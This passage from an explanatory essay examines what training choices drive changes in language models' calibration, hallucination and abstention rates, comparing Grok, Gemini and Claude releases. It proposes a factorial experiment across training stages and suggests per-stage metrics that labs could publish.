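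| Versions of one open model from each training stage | The base model | Whether the data or the objective caused the change, since both differ between stages |
| Successive versions of a closed model | The developer, and perhaps the base model | Which of many changes mattered |
| Comparisons between labs | The questions and the prompt | Almost everything about training |
| A lab's account of its intentions | Nothing | Whether training had the intended effect |

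The experiments at the top of the table are the least informative about any particular company. Damani and colleagues changed only the reward, so they could be fairly sure that it changed calibration in their model, but this is no evidence that Google used such a reward. A convincing explanation of a closed family therefore needs experiments showing that a training choice can cause the effect, documents showing that the lab made that choice between two releases, and evidence that the models changed in the expected way.

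xAI has the most complete case. Controlled experiments show that rewards can correct overconfidence, and the company describes lowering rewards for undesirable behaviour. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.58 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the single-agent version of Grok 4.20. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also fell, from 64% to 17%, so stated confidence and abstention improved together.

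xAI doesn't report the accuracy behind the calibration errors, and higher accuracy alone would lower them. If Grok's confidence had stayed the same, accuracy would have had to rise by about 39 points to explain the whole drop. That would be a large increase, but Grok 4.20 had access to xAI's internal tools during its evaluations, which could have helped it answer more questions correctly. xAI also doesn't say when it introduced the penalty, so Grok 4 may have had it too.

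For Gemini 3.1 Pro, experiments and the model's behaviour both suggest a change after pretraining, but no document identifies the change. Claude Fable 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor, though a reader who had only Anthropic's constitution would probably have expected it to decline more often. This is a good reason to treat stated intentions as the weakest kind of evidence.

Comparisons between labs can rule out explanations. For example, comparing just Grok 4 and GPT-5 showed that accuracy alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate. But labs differ in so many ways that even many such comparisons wouldn't identify a cause.

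### An experiment that could decide

To separate the explanations, researchers would train 16 versions of one base model, covering every combination of four choices that can each be on or off: instruction tuning, preference training, correctness rewards and examples of declining to answer. They should train each version at least three times with different random seeds, for at least 48 runs in total, because chance differences, such as the order of the examples, can also change the results.

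Crossing the choices means that every run helps estimate the effect of every choice. Suppose ECE varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, which is large enough to hide many of the effects of interest. In the full design, each choice is on in 24 runs and off in 24, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.03 × √(1/24 + 1/24), or about 0.009. The design would also show whether, for example, correctness rewards harm calibration more after preference training than without it.

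A version that skips a stage also gets less training, which could itself affect calibration. If the skipped stage uses rewards, researchers could replace it with training on random rewards, a control that Agnihotri and Kapoor used. The versions would then train for the same length of time but differ in what the reward favoured.

Each version would need several tests of confidence on the same questions: token probability, sampling confidence, stated confidence, and how often it declines under different stated penalties. To control for accuracy, each version should rate a fixed set of answers as well as its own. The competing explanations predict different results:

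- If preference training is to blame, stated confidence should rise when that stage is on, and more so with a reward model that marks down hedges.
- If correctness rewards are to blame, the harm should appear without any preference training, and it should shrink when the reward includes a proper scoring rule.
- If labs mainly set a threshold for answering, examples of declining should change how often the model abstains but leave its discrimination and stated confidence about the same.

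The researchers would then repeat everything on base models from other developers, because the same tuning affected Gemma and Llama so differently. Three base models would require 144 runs in total. The researchers could halve that number by training only the eight versions in which an even number of the four choices is on. Each choice would still be on in four versions and off in four, but they could no longer tell some combined effects apart.

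Public releases already make much of this possible at small scale. With Olmo 3's published data and intermediate versions, researchers can change one stage and rerun the rest. They could then repeat the experiment on the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 base models. Earlier studies cover parts of the design. Damani and colleagues varied the reward, and Huang and colleagues varied the instruction data on three base models, but neither team varied both together. Pretraining is the hardest stage to vary because training a new base model costs far more than rerunning the later stages.

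Small open models can't show what happened during Gemini's or Claude's training, but the labs could publish some useful numbers without releasing any weights. The most useful would be accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the share of questions declined, measured on the base model and after each later training stage. OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023, but only for the base and final models. A lab could also state how its rewards treat a wrong answer compared with "I don't know", and report how often its model is right when made to guess on questions it had declined. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same four measures at each stage since Gemini 3 Pro would show at which stage the 38-point drop happened.
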